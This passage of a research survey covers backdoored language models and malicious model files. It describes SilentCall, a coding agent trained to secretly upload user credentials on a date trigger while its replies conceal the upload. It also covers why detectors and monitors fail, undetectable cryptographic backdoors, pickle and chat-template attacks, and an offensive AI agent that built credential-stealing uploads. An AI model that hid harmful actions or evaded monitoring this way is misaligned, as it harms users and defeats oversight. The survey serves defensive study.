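*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor that would be more useful to a real attacker. Its models are coding agents that act by issuing tool calls, which are requests to run a command or use another program. Once the date in the model's instructions reaches 2026, the model adds a tool call that uploads the user's credentials.

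To make the training data, the researchers had a language model write about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes programming tasks. They used each conversation twice. The clean copy gave a year before 2026 and kept the original tool calls. The poisoned copy gave the year as 2026 and contained one extra call, the upload. The assistant's reply to the user was the same in both copies, so it described only the legitimate work.

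This taught the model to hide the upload, even though the researchers never rewarded it for this. When they showed the original model the same upload and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The backdoored models, based on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, never mentioned it under the standard settings. They made the upload on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it. In 95% to 97% of triggered cases, the upload came alongside the call the user needed, where a person skimming the list could easily miss it.

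Pallakonda and colleagues then trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Reliable backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. As in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. This extends the finding to a more complicated behaviour, though only for fine-tuning and one small model.

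The clean examples served to keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models made the upload on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to plant the backdoor and at least as many clean ones to keep it hidden.

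The researchers tried four ways to detect the backdoor.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls and conversation | Caught every upload and flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Make the model's output more random | The weights and a way to recognise the harmful call | The upload appeared on 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary prompts |
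| Measure how far training moved the weights | The base model and the training recipe | The largest shift was 2.2 times (smaller model) or 1.5 times (larger model) that of a clean comparison model |
| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean comparison model | No reliable difference |

Checking tool calls is the most practical option for a company that runs an agent. A small classifier rates every call. A language model then reads the conversation around the calls rated critical and decides whether the user's request justifies them. The classifier alone caught every upload but flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. Adding the language model cut this to 1.73%, with an average delay of about half a second per call. An agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would still trigger about 17 false alarms daily.

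All the malicious calls contained the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate shows that the monitor could recognise one attack in many different conversations, but gives little evidence of how it would handle other attacks. A monitor also cannot show that a model is safe before installation, because it can detect a harmful call only when the model makes it.

The randomness test runs a model at a high temperature, a setting that makes it pick unlikely tokens more readily. The backdoored models then sometimes made the upload without the trigger, while clean models trained on the same conversations never did in 12,000 trials. But the researchers recognised the upload by its exact text, which a real tester would not know. They suggest recognising it with the classifier from the tool-call monitor, but have not tested this on other attacks. An attacker can also make uploads without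 the trigger slightly less frequent with an extra round of reinforcement learning.

Measuring the weights is harder than the table may suggest. The researchers compared the distribution of numbers in each part of the model before and after training. The clean version of the larger model shifted much more than the backdoored version of the smaller one (0.028 against 0.0067 on their scale), so no single threshold works for both. The tester therefore needs a clean model trained with the same recipe to compare against, but a dishonest publisher can lie about the recipe.

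The benchmarks failed to detect the backdoors because they measure average behaviour on ordinary prompts, where a backdoored model behaves like a clean one. On a test of truthfulness, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart. On a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, the backdoored models did better than the clean ones.

### Testing with less information

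Some testers can only type prompts and read the answers. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) suggest using each answer as the next prompt. With no user to keep it on topic, the text may drift towards whatever the fine-tuning data contained and eventually contain a trigger.

Researchers planted backdoors in six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights. On each model, they started chains of up to ten steps from 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke. Only 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) raised an alarm, but they included at least one on five of the six models, and a tester needs only one. Repeating the same prompt ten times raised an alarm for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

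For two of the five models, only one chain out of 20 succeeded. If the true success rate for such a model is 5% per chain, a tester who ran 20 new chains would miss the backdoor 36% of the time. One of the two detections, on Llama 3.2, is doubtful. The method raised two false alarms on the clean version of that model, after its text had drifted to surveillance cameras and a science-fiction surveillance system. The only alarm on the backdoored version was also in the surveillance category, so it may have been false too.

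The experiment made the backdoors unusually easy to find. Of the 2,000 training examples, 1,600 were poisoned, and the results of Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that such a mix makes a backdoor leak. The triggers were ordinary requests, such as asking to see login credentials, which are much more likely than a random string to come up in a conversation by chance. The models also responded by naming the type of attack, so the tester only had to search for those names.

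*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, a system that combines several kinds of evidence. Its scanner tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers and searches the output for requests to run programs, download files or read data. It also looks for unusual activity inside the model and compares the weights with those of a trusted original, if the tester has one. It then labels the model backdoored, suspicious or clean.

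Tanveer tried the scanner on five backdoored and 17 clean models. It labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A company that rejected only models labelled backdoored would have caught four of the five with no false alarms, but one that accepted only models labelled clean would have rejected all 22. Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules using these same models, so the scanner would probably do worse on new ones. He presents it as a tool for deciding what to investigate, not for certifying that a model is clean.

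His other experiments show why suspicious signs are so common. He planted a backdoor in Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion weights, by changing about 0.0002% of them. The model's preferred next token stayed the same at every position in eight test prompts. Comparing the weights with the originals made the edit obvious, since the most heavily changed row was 226 standard deviations above the average. But edits to two other models also produced outliers, of about 105 and 92 standard deviations, even though neither model gave the intended output. Benign fine-tuning can also produce outliers.

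### What happens when scanners meet a whole hub

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI to develop backdoor detectors. The organisers gave research teams clean and backdoored models to learn from, then scored the teams' detectors on unseen models. The programme began with image classifiers and later added language models.

The programme's final report, published in 2026, describes two main approaches. In weight analysis, a detector learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones by statistical patterns in their weights. In trigger inversion, the detector searches for an input that forces the model into a particular output. The report treats this work as a foundation for detection, with important problems still unsolved. One is "natural" trojans, inputs that act like triggers in models nobody has tampered with, so a detector can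 find a real weakness in a model that no one has attacked.

Good scores in such contests may not carry over to other models. Hasan and Hossain note that a scanner called BAIT came first in one TrojAI round and had an average score of 0.98 in its developers' tests on 153 language models. The score is the probability that the scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the type of model, and did not finish within 24 hours on one type. The two measures are not directly comparable, but Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that BAIT performed worse than its developers had claimed. No outside group has yet run a similar test on Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner.

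Even a good scanner would raise mostly false alarms on a large hub if backdoored models are rare there, as they probably are. Nobody knows how many of Hugging Face's 3,273,389 model repositories contain a backdoor, but suppose ten do. Suppose also that a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and raises false alarms on 1% of clean ones. It would flag nine of the ten backdoored models and about 32,700 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 3,600 would be correct.

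In general, if a share π of models is backdoored, and the scanner has a detection rate s and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are correct is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

For half the alarms in this example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 364,000. Proving that a scanner is that reliable would require testing it on around a million clean models, far more than the 13 and 17 in the experiments above. Running a second scanner on the flagged models would help only if the two made different mistakes, and an unusual but clean model may well set off both.

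A scanner is more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion. If a company thinks a model has a 1% chance of being backdoored, perhaps because a stranger uploaded it under a well-known developer's name, an alarm from the same scanner raises that chance to about 48%. That would easily justify refusing the model or examining it further.

### Backdoors that no test can find

No practical test can detect certain backdoors, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this for two situations.

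The first result concerns testers who can query a model but cannot look inside it. The attack uses digital signatures, which are cryptographic proofs that the holder of a secret key approved an exact sequence of bytes. The attacker adds a hidden check to the model so that it gives the attacker's output if part of the input contains a valid signature, and behaves normally otherwise. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. If the signature scheme is secure, no tester can do this efficiently, even by querying both models. Someone who sees a few triggered inputs still cannot make new ones.

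The other result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to some simple kinds of model. One of these uses a method called random Fourier features, which fills a layer with random numbers, leaves it fixed and trains only the layer after it. The attacker trains the model normally on unaltered data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling these numbers apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The attacker, who knows the pattern, can change the model's output by slightly altering the input.

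The second proof does not cover large language models, because they are transformers, a much more complicated design in which training changes nearly all the weights. The signature construction is more general, but its proof does not cover testers who can read the weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic checks into transformers in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. Their design prevents a tester from finding the trigger even with full access to the weights. They acknowledge that the backdoor is not completely undetectable, because a tester might still notice the unusual structure.

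These results rule out a scanner that is guaranteed to catch every possible backdoor. They leave open whether scanners can detect the backdoors attackers are likely to use, and Bullwinkel and colleagues detected most of the fine-tuned backdoors in their experiments. The proofs also apply only to searching for a backdoor before anyone uses it. A coding agent with a perfectly hidden backdoor still has to issue a harmful command to do damage, and a monitor can block that command.

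### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) prove that this is sometimes possible, even for backdoors that nobody can detect.

As a simplified example, suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). A user who wants f(x) picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second from the first. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x does not reach it. Each of the two inputs looks random, and if the model is right on nearly all random inputs, the result is almost certainly correct.

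This works because the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. The proofs cover linear and polynomial functions and some others with similarly simple structure. Nobody knows of such a structure in the correct responses to programming requests, so the guarantee does not extend to coding agents.

For language models, researchers rely on methods that have worked in experiments but come with no proof. *Backdoor Collapse* and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* both describe methods that exploit internal mechanisms shared by known and unknown backdoors. Researchers can also prune a model, which means disabling selected neurons. When Tanveer pruned 1% of certain rows of weights, the backdoor in Phi-2 survived, but the backdoors in two other models stopped producing their exact output.

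Tanveer also rounded the weights of these three models to four bits, and none of them produced the attacker's exact output afterwards. He used simple rounding rather than the usual quantisation methods, and did not test whether the models remained useful. An attacker who expects quantisation can design a backdoor that survives it or, as Egashira and colleagues showed, one that appears because of it.

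Removal avoids false alarms, since a hub or company can treat every model without deciding which ones are backdoored. But treating every model takes extra computing and may reduce quality, even though nearly all of the models were probably clean. The hub or company also can't directly check that the treatment worked, because it doesn't know the trigger. A treated model may look safer but still have its backdoor, as some did in *Sleeper Agents*.

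## Why no backdoored model was confirmed in state-linked campaigns in 2025

A backdoor that costs under $50 to plant and is hard to find ought to appeal to government hackers. Kaspersky, whose research team follows more than 900 APT groups and operations, warned of APT groups distributing backdoored versions of AI models in a press release of 25 November 2024, *Backdoored AI, supply chain on open-source and hacktivists alliances*. Its full forecast, *Advanced threat predictions for 2025*, said APT groups would most likely target popular open-source models and datasets during 2025, planting "malicious code or biases" that would be hard to detect and would spread widely.

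In *Advanced threat predictions for 2026*, Kaspersky researcher Kucherin (2026) judged on 5 March 2026 that seven of the eight forecasts had been fulfilled and this one had not. Kaspersky had observed no confirmed cases in 2025 of "widely distributed large AI models being deliberately backdoored and later uncovered in APT campaigns".

He marked the other forecasts generously. He counted one about deepfakes as fulfilled because hackers had used AI to forge identity documents, including military IDs, in one campaign against South Korean targets. If Kaspersky had known of a case that partly fit the forecast about models, he would probably have given that forecast some credit.

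Kucherin also wrote that "this case" confirms that attackers are targeting AI toolchains and the open-source software around them, but he named no case, possibly because a sentence was lost in editing. His examples elsewhere in the review, such as a worm that infected more than 500 npm packages, involve general software. The review is therefore evidence that Kaspersky knew of no backdoored model, but the claim about AI toolchains needs other sources.

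### What the wording leaves out

The original forecast covered both models and datasets, and included malicious code as well as changed behaviour. Kucherin's statement covers only backdoored models, and its wording narrows it further.

Kucherin's claim covers only models that are large and widely distributed, though he gives no minimum size. Hackers who want to spy on one ministry would do better to alter the copy of a model on that ministry's server, where fewer people will ever test it, than to distribute a backdoored model widely. If they succeeded, it would not contradict his claim. The size requirement also excludes the small classifiers that companies use to flag malware, and an attacker might well want such a classifier to miss one particular program.

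A backdoor is planted deliberately, so investigators have to show that someone intended the fault and that it did not arise by accident in training. To confirm a backdoor, they also have to examine the model and establish what it does. If an intelligence agency did this and kept the result secret, Kaspersky would not know.

Counting only APT campaigns excludes backdoored models made by criminals, pranksters and researchers. It also excludes any model that investigators have not found in a real intrusion, such as one whose backdoor has not yet reached its trigger date.

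### Other accounts of the same year

Trend Micro, another large security company, covered 2025 and the first three months of 2026 in *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025* (Lee, Kakara and Hacquebord, 2026). The report focuses on groups aligned with China, Russia and North Korea. It describes attacks on programmers, software suppliers and the devices that connect company networks to the internet. It also describes LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to write the commands it runs, but mentions no backdoored model.

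The absence of such a case from the annual reviews is weaker evidence than Kucherin's statement, because he was answering the question and the review teams were not. It is still some evidence, since a team that had found a state-linked group backdooring a popular model would have had strong reason to include it in an annual review.

The opening summary of TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* refers to "real-world incidents" on Hugging Face and GitHub that highlight the risk of backdoored models, but identifies neither the incidents nor the attackers. The incidents could have involved ordinary malware in model files, which researchers have repeatedly found on Hugging Face.

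Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes hackers using AI models throughout their attacks and jailbreaking the models to get past their restrictions. In these cases the model is the hacker's tool, and nobody has tampered with it on its way to a victim.

Government evaluators also could not establish by testing whether a model had a backdoor, because ordinary prompts rarely trigger one and IARPA's TrojAI programme did not solve the problem of detecting them.

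### Three cases that come close

AISLE cites PoisonGPT, a copy of GPT-J that Mithril Security edited in 2023 to state one falsehood, as evidence that backdoored models have "already happened in the wild". The copy reached a public hub, where it looked just like the real model, so it is good evidence that an impostor could get that far. But Mithril's researchers made it as a demonstration, not an attack. It predates the forecast by more than a year, and no state-linked group was involved.

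A stronger candidate is DeepSeek-R1, a large and very widely used open-weight model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator deliberately backdoored it in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. They write that this later allowed users to bypass the model's safety restrictions. If their account is right, the case would fall outside Kucherin's statement mainly because Pliny acted alone, without state backing.

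Banerjee and Aarne's source is an article Pliny himself co-wrote. To confirm that his text caused the behaviour, someone would need to train a comparable model without it, or at least find the text in DeepSeek's training data. Jailbreak prompts circulate widely online, so a model could also learn to respond to a well-known one that nobody planted for that purpose.

The case still matters because Kucherin ended with a broader claim, no longer limited to APTs, that direct large-scale backdooring of AI models had "not yet been documented". Banerjee and Aarne would disagree, but they don't offer a state-linked case. Their detailed example of a state attack is imagined and set in late 2028.

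The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt contained politically sensitive words. This looks a lot like a backdoor, since the model behaves worse under a condition that a tester might never try. There is also a possible motive, because such words might appear in software written for groups that the Chinese government watches.

But CrowdStrike did not show that anyone intended the effect. Training a model to treat certain subjects differently could unintentionally make the code it writes about them less secure. DeepSeek's training records might show whether the effect was deliberate, but outside investigators have only the finished weights. If it was deliberate, DeepSeek would be a publisher sabotaging its own product, and whether that counts as an APT campaign would depend on who gave the order.

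### Why hackers may not have tried

The simplest explanation is that state-linked hackers had easier ways to break into their targets. Kucherin describes operations attributed to the North Korean group BlueNoroff that spread malicious packages for the programming language Go. Lee and colleagues describe another North Korean group that sent programmers fake job offers along with infected npm packages. Malware delivered this way can take effect as soon as the victim runs it.

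An attack that uses a backdoored model requires more steps to succeed. The victim must choose the altered copy, use it for a task in which the trigger appears, and give it enough permission to do harm. The harmful command must then work on the victim's system. If each of these four steps succeeded half the time, one attempt in 16 would succeed.

Easier alternatives explain well why backdoored models would be rare, but they explain less well why there would be none, mainly because state-linked groups don't always take the easiest route. Whoever was behind the XZ backdoor spent years preparing it. Banerjee and Aarne mention Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged nuclear facilities, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. A group with a large budget can also use several methods at once, and the modelling work is cheap. AISLE spent about $30 on computing for its experiment.

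Perhaps a backdoor was of too little use to hackers before companies began to run models as agents, because a harmful command in a plain chat window is only text. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar argument about sabotage, by which they mean making a rival's models perform worse. They think states are unlikely to invest much in it while AI is not yet central to developing weapons, though they expect this to change.

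However, agents were already in use in 2025. Banerjee and Aarne note that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said AI had written all of his code contributions that December. A backdoor can also work without an agent if programmers accept the code a model suggests.

In one experiment, AISLE trained five models to add an unrequested line when they repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models added the line in all 613 kernel tests and in none of the 328 tests on other code, and they still made the correct repair every time. The line was harmless, but a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved it. A real attacker would want the models to add a subtle security hole instead, which is harder to train them to do, and would then have to find out where the code had ended up. Limited access therefore explains attackers' restraint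 less well at the end of 2025 than it did in 2023.

A third possibility is that the models most people use come from a few publishers that are hard to break into. As described earlier, a few base models can have many descendants. To backdoor a widely distributed model, an attacker has to break into one of these publishers, poison its training data or persuade many people to download an unofficial copy. The best-known coding agents are even harder to reach this way. Claude Code, for example, normally runs on a closed model, so a tampered file on a public hub would not affect it.

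This explanation assumes that the publishers are well guarded, which Banerjee and Aarne doubt. They consider the main defences, including AI infrastructure security and training data auditing, significantly underdeveloped. If Pliny's account is correct, he influenced a leading model without breaking into anything. Having few publishers also helps a patient attacker, because compromising one would reach many users. Anyone with a Hugging Face account can also still publish unofficial copies of models.

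Hackers may also have started too late for any results to appear in 2025. Documents planted on the web may take a year or more to affect a released model, so a group that took an interest when coding agents became popular might have had nothing ready by December.

### Why a real attack could stay unknown

The lack of confirmed cases in 2025 would be weak evidence that no backdoored models were used if nobody could have detected one. Microsoft's scanner appeared only in February 2026, after the period Kucherin reviewed, and it cannot examine closed models, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

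Investigators had two other ways to find a backdoor in 2025. They could compare an unofficial copy with the official weights, which would expose tampering with the copy but not a backdoor already in the official release. They could also work backwards from the damage. A backdoor that steals passwords has to send them somewhere, and the victim's security team may notice the connection and trace it to the model, much as Freund traced slow logins to XZ.

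An investigation could easily end before anyone examined the model's weights. An agent that runs a harmful command may have read a malicious web page or made a mistake. Both explanations are more familiar than a backdoor, so an investigator might settle on one and delete the model without looking further, particularly if the command never appeared again in testing.

Even if investigators confirmed a backdoor, they might not be able to identify who planted it. Lee and colleagues describe how hard attribution has become for ordinary attacks. After an attack on Polish energy facilities in December 2025, the security company ESET blamed the Russian group Sandworm, while Poland's CERT Polska blamed another Russian group, Ghost Blizzard. Chinese groups also share access to the networks they have broken into, which makes their traces harder to tell apart.

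Kucherin expects attribution to get even harder. Analysts have often recognised hackers by their programming habits or by mistakes typical of speakers of a certain language, and AI-written code has fewer of both. Model weights have neither, so investigators would have to rely on other evidence, such as the account that uploaded the model or the server that received the stolen data.

Failed attribution could have hidden one or two cases, but it is a poor explanation for the complete absence of confirmed cases. If investigators were finding backdoors and failing to identify who made them, there should be public reports of unattributed backdoors, like those companies regularly publish about ordinary malware. By December 2026, no one appears to have reported a confirmed, deliberate but unattributed backdoor in a popular model.

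### How much the silence is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far an absence of reports should change someone's mind. Let p be the probability, before looking at any reports, that a state-linked group backdoored a widely distributed model in 2025. Let d be the probability that, if this happened, somebody would have found it, confirmed it and made it public by March 2026. If it didn't happen, assume that nobody reported it by mistake. The probability that it happened despite the silence is then

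p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 10%. If a real case would come to light 90% of the time, the top of the fraction is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the bottom is 0.01 + 0.9 = 0.91. The probability falls to about 1.1%, so the lack of a confirmed case is strong evidence that there wasn't one. If a real case would come to light only 5% of the time, the top is 0.095 and the bottom is 0.995. The probability is still about 9.5%, so the lack of a confirmed case is almost worthless as evidence.

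The 10% is only an illustration. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 9% with good detection and 49% with poor detection.

Nobody has measured d, but it is the product of the chances of success at several steps, so it can be small even when none of those chances is very low. If investigators had a 40% chance of noticing the backdoor, a 50% chance of showing that it was deliberate and a 50% chance of linking it to a state, d would be 10%. The probability would then fall from 10% to about 9.1%.

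The evidence on backdoor detection in 2025 suggests that d, the chance of detecting a backdoored model, was nearer to 10% than to 90%. The argument that state-linked groups left model weights alone therefore has to rest mostly on what they were doing instead. The evidence for that is better, because researchers caught them using malicious packages and fake job offers. These cases also make the availability of easier methods the best supported of the five explanations, though a group that attacks packages could be attacking models as well.

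### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation leads to a different expectation about what investigators will see next.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Easier routes worked | State-linked groups turn to weights once package registries become harder to abuse |
| A backdoor gave too little access | Cases appear as companies give more agents terminals and passwords |
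| A few guarded publishers supply most models | Backdoors turn up in unofficial copies and adapters, and hardly ever in official releases |
| Nobody could detect a backdoor | Better scanners find old backdoors in models from 2025 |
| Nobody could attribute a backdoor | Investigators confirm deliberate backdoors but cannot name who made them |

The expectation about detection is the easiest to test, because anyone who has kept a model file from 2025 can examine it again with a better tool, whereas the logs from an ordinary intrusion may be gone within months. Suppose the probability of an undetected backdoor is 9.5%, and a new scan of popular models from that year would find a real backdoor half the time. If the scan found nothing, the probability would drop to about 5%. The scan would have to cover official releases as well as copies, and analysts would have to rule out false alarms.

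The explanations based on easier routes and limited access are harder to separate, because package registries may tighten their security in the same months that companies give agents more power. A first state-linked case could then fit both explanations. If the attackers targeted agents while packages were still easy to poison, access would be the more likely reason for the timing. A captured planning document or testimony in a criminal case would be better evidence, since it might show directly what a group had considered and rejected.

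### The position in late 2026

No security company or government appears to have published a confirmed case by December 2026. In November, Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reported that Microsoft had not seen hackers use Lazarus, the weight-editing method of Zeng and colleagues. That is reassuring about Lazarus, but it doesn't cover older methods such as fine-tuning.

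Security specialists disagree about how worried to be. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, accepts that companies should prepare but says Microsoft's framing "gets ahead of the evidence". He also objects that Microsoft recommends using advanced AI agents to look for suspicious edits in weights but published no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. An agent that catches edits made in an experiment may not catch an attacker who has designed around it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt.

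Attackers kept using model hubs. Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face and reported in November 2026 that five models were malicious. Their makers had used appended malware and chat templates, and the models had 2,428 downloads in total. Kaspersky's original forecast included malicious code, so an APT that used these methods would fulfil its wording without backdooring any weights.

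The security company HarfangLab now predicts that attackers will intensify data poisoning, while Kucherin's predictions for 2026 include no new forecast about backdoored models. He predicts that hackers who break into a company will change the instructions or settings of its AI agents, for example so that an agent downloads malware every time it starts.

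## Model files that carry malware or hidden instructions

An attacker can leave a model's weights unchanged and still harm people who download it, because their computers run some of the other files in the repository as programs. Attackers on Hugging Face have used settings files, templates and scripts this way.

### From download to first answer

Suppose the company in our example loads a model with the Transformers library. The library reads a settings file, which describes the network's design and names the code that builds it. It runs that code to create an empty network, then opens the weights file and copies the numbers into the network. It also loads the tokenizer and the chat template, which the software runs whenever a programmer sends a message.

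An attacker can interfere at almost any of these steps. The settings file can point to the attacker's code, and some kinds of weights file can run commands when opened. Malicious code launched either way usually runs once, when the model loads, while a malicious template affects conversations for as long as the company uses the model.

A GGUF file combines the weights, settings, tokenizer and template. The security company Pillar Security says the quantised models in these files can be 50% to 75% smaller than the originals. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. Developers typically release only the full-precision weights, and volunteers make the GGUF copies. The volunteer who made the company's smaller copy could therefore have changed the template as well as the weights.

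### Weights files that run code

Pickle is a Python module for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. These instructions can call functions, so an attacker can write a file that starts a program when someone loads it. PyTorch's traditional format for weights is a compressed pickle file, so opening a model from a stranger could run malicious code.

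In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's computer. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI. Screenshots of the repositories suggest the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025).

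The uploader had compressed the files in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which is probably why Picklescan missed them. The pickle data also broke off shortly after the malicious code, and ReversingLabs tested whether this alone could evade the scanner. Its researchers made a harmless pickle file that wrote text to disk, and Picklescan gave a warning. When they inserted one stray byte near the end, Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function, while Python still wrote the text before it reached the fault. This happened because Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for threats, while Python carries out each instruction as it reads it.

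ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle broken files.

It is not clear that anyone meant to attack real users. PyTorch's normal loading function could not open the 7z files, so someone who followed the usual steps would have seen an error. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method. Help Net Security reports signs that researchers were behind them. But the models opened the user's machine to an outsider, and JFrog, another security company, pointed out that researchers' uploads usually demonstrate a weakness without causing harm.

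Picklescan's more basic problem was that it relied on a list of dangerous functions. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx found functions missing from the list that could also run code. PyTorch has since changed its loading software, which from version 2.6 accepts only weights by default and blocks this kind of malicious pickle.

Attackers have kept trying anyway, perhaps because many people run old versions. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a pickle file that stayed on the hub for three days in March 2026 and was downloaded 108 times. Each of the hub's scanners either found no issue or had not yet examined it. Anyone who checked the file's size could have seen that it was not a real model, because it was 10.2 kilobytes and even a small language model is hundreds of megabytes.

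The Safetensors file format avoids the problem. It holds the model's weights and a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights. It contains no instructions to run, so opening the file cannot start a program. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) cites a security company as saying that the format also does not allow extra data after the weights.

These protections apply only to the weights file. A repository with safetensors weights can still include a malicious script, settings file or template, and the weights can still contain a backdoor or pieces of a hidden program.

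### Code that users agree to run

Some models have designs that the Transformers library does not recognise, so their developers put the necessary Python code in the repository. The library runs this code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. The code then has the same access to files and passwords as the user's own programs. It can run before the library reads any weights, so safetensors offers no protection against it.

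ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes malicious repositories that JFrog found in November 2026 and that used the trust_remote_code setting. On 24 November, a new account uploaded a credential stealer disguised as a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. The settings file pointed to code that collected passwords and access keys from the server. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the template was written to escape the limits that Transformers places on templates. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickle files and the template, but neither protects a user who has turned on trust_remote_code.

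JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent, ARTEX, is designed for offensive hacking and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it ran the stealer on its own machine. The stealer sent the machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including the agent's OpenAI key, a database password and a list of the agent's tasks. The machine was also running a phishing server.

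Five hours later the account changed its name and published another model, this time without a weights file. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Two posed as usable models, nine were malformed uploads for testing how a loader would react, and two appear to have been for storing stolen data.

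JFrog found no sign of a real victim and has not identified the person directing the agent. The techniques were mostly familiar, but an agent that can make and test a dozen uploads in a few hours makes it easier to find one that gets past the scanners. The stealer sent the stolen data to Hugging Face, which many companies let their model servers contact. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing those servers to download from the hub but not upload to it.

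An attacker can also ask users to run a script, as the false Privacy Filter release of May 2026 did. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the impostor's description differed from OpenAI's only in telling users to run a file from the repository. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched its instructions from a public text-sharing site. The attackers could therefore change the malware without editing the repository, and anyone who scanned the repository would find only a small downloader. On Mac and Linux computers, the malicious step failed without showing an error.

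HiddenLayer considers both the 244,000 downloads and the page's 667 likes almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. HiddenLayer published no similar evidence about the downloads, but someone who can create hundreds of fake accounts can presumably automate downloads too.

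Even an accurate download count would not measure infections, because users also had to run the script on a Windows machine. Fadilpašić nevertheless wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the attackers had distributed the malware to more than 240,000 computers. HiddenLayer does not give a number of victims. It found six other repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded on 24 April, so the campaign had run for about two weeks before anyone reported it.

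### Instructions hidden in a chat template

Chat templates are programs too. Most are written in Jinja2, a language that can repeat steps, test conditions and edit text. If the loading software does not restrict it, a template may be able to run commands on the computer. In May 2024 a researcher disclosed this weakness in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, and its maintainers fixed it. Hugging Face published an analysis of the exploit that month (Ecosyste.ms, 2024). JFrog advises anyone who suspects a GGUF file to extract the template and search it for the names of functions that could reach the operating system.

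Restricting templates in this way does not stop them from writing text for the model, because that is their job. Fogel and colleagues showed how an attacker could use this to plant a backdoor. Let m be a conversation, T(m) the text that the original template produces from it, and π the attacker's hidden instruction. The altered template T′ works as follows:

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger, and

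T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

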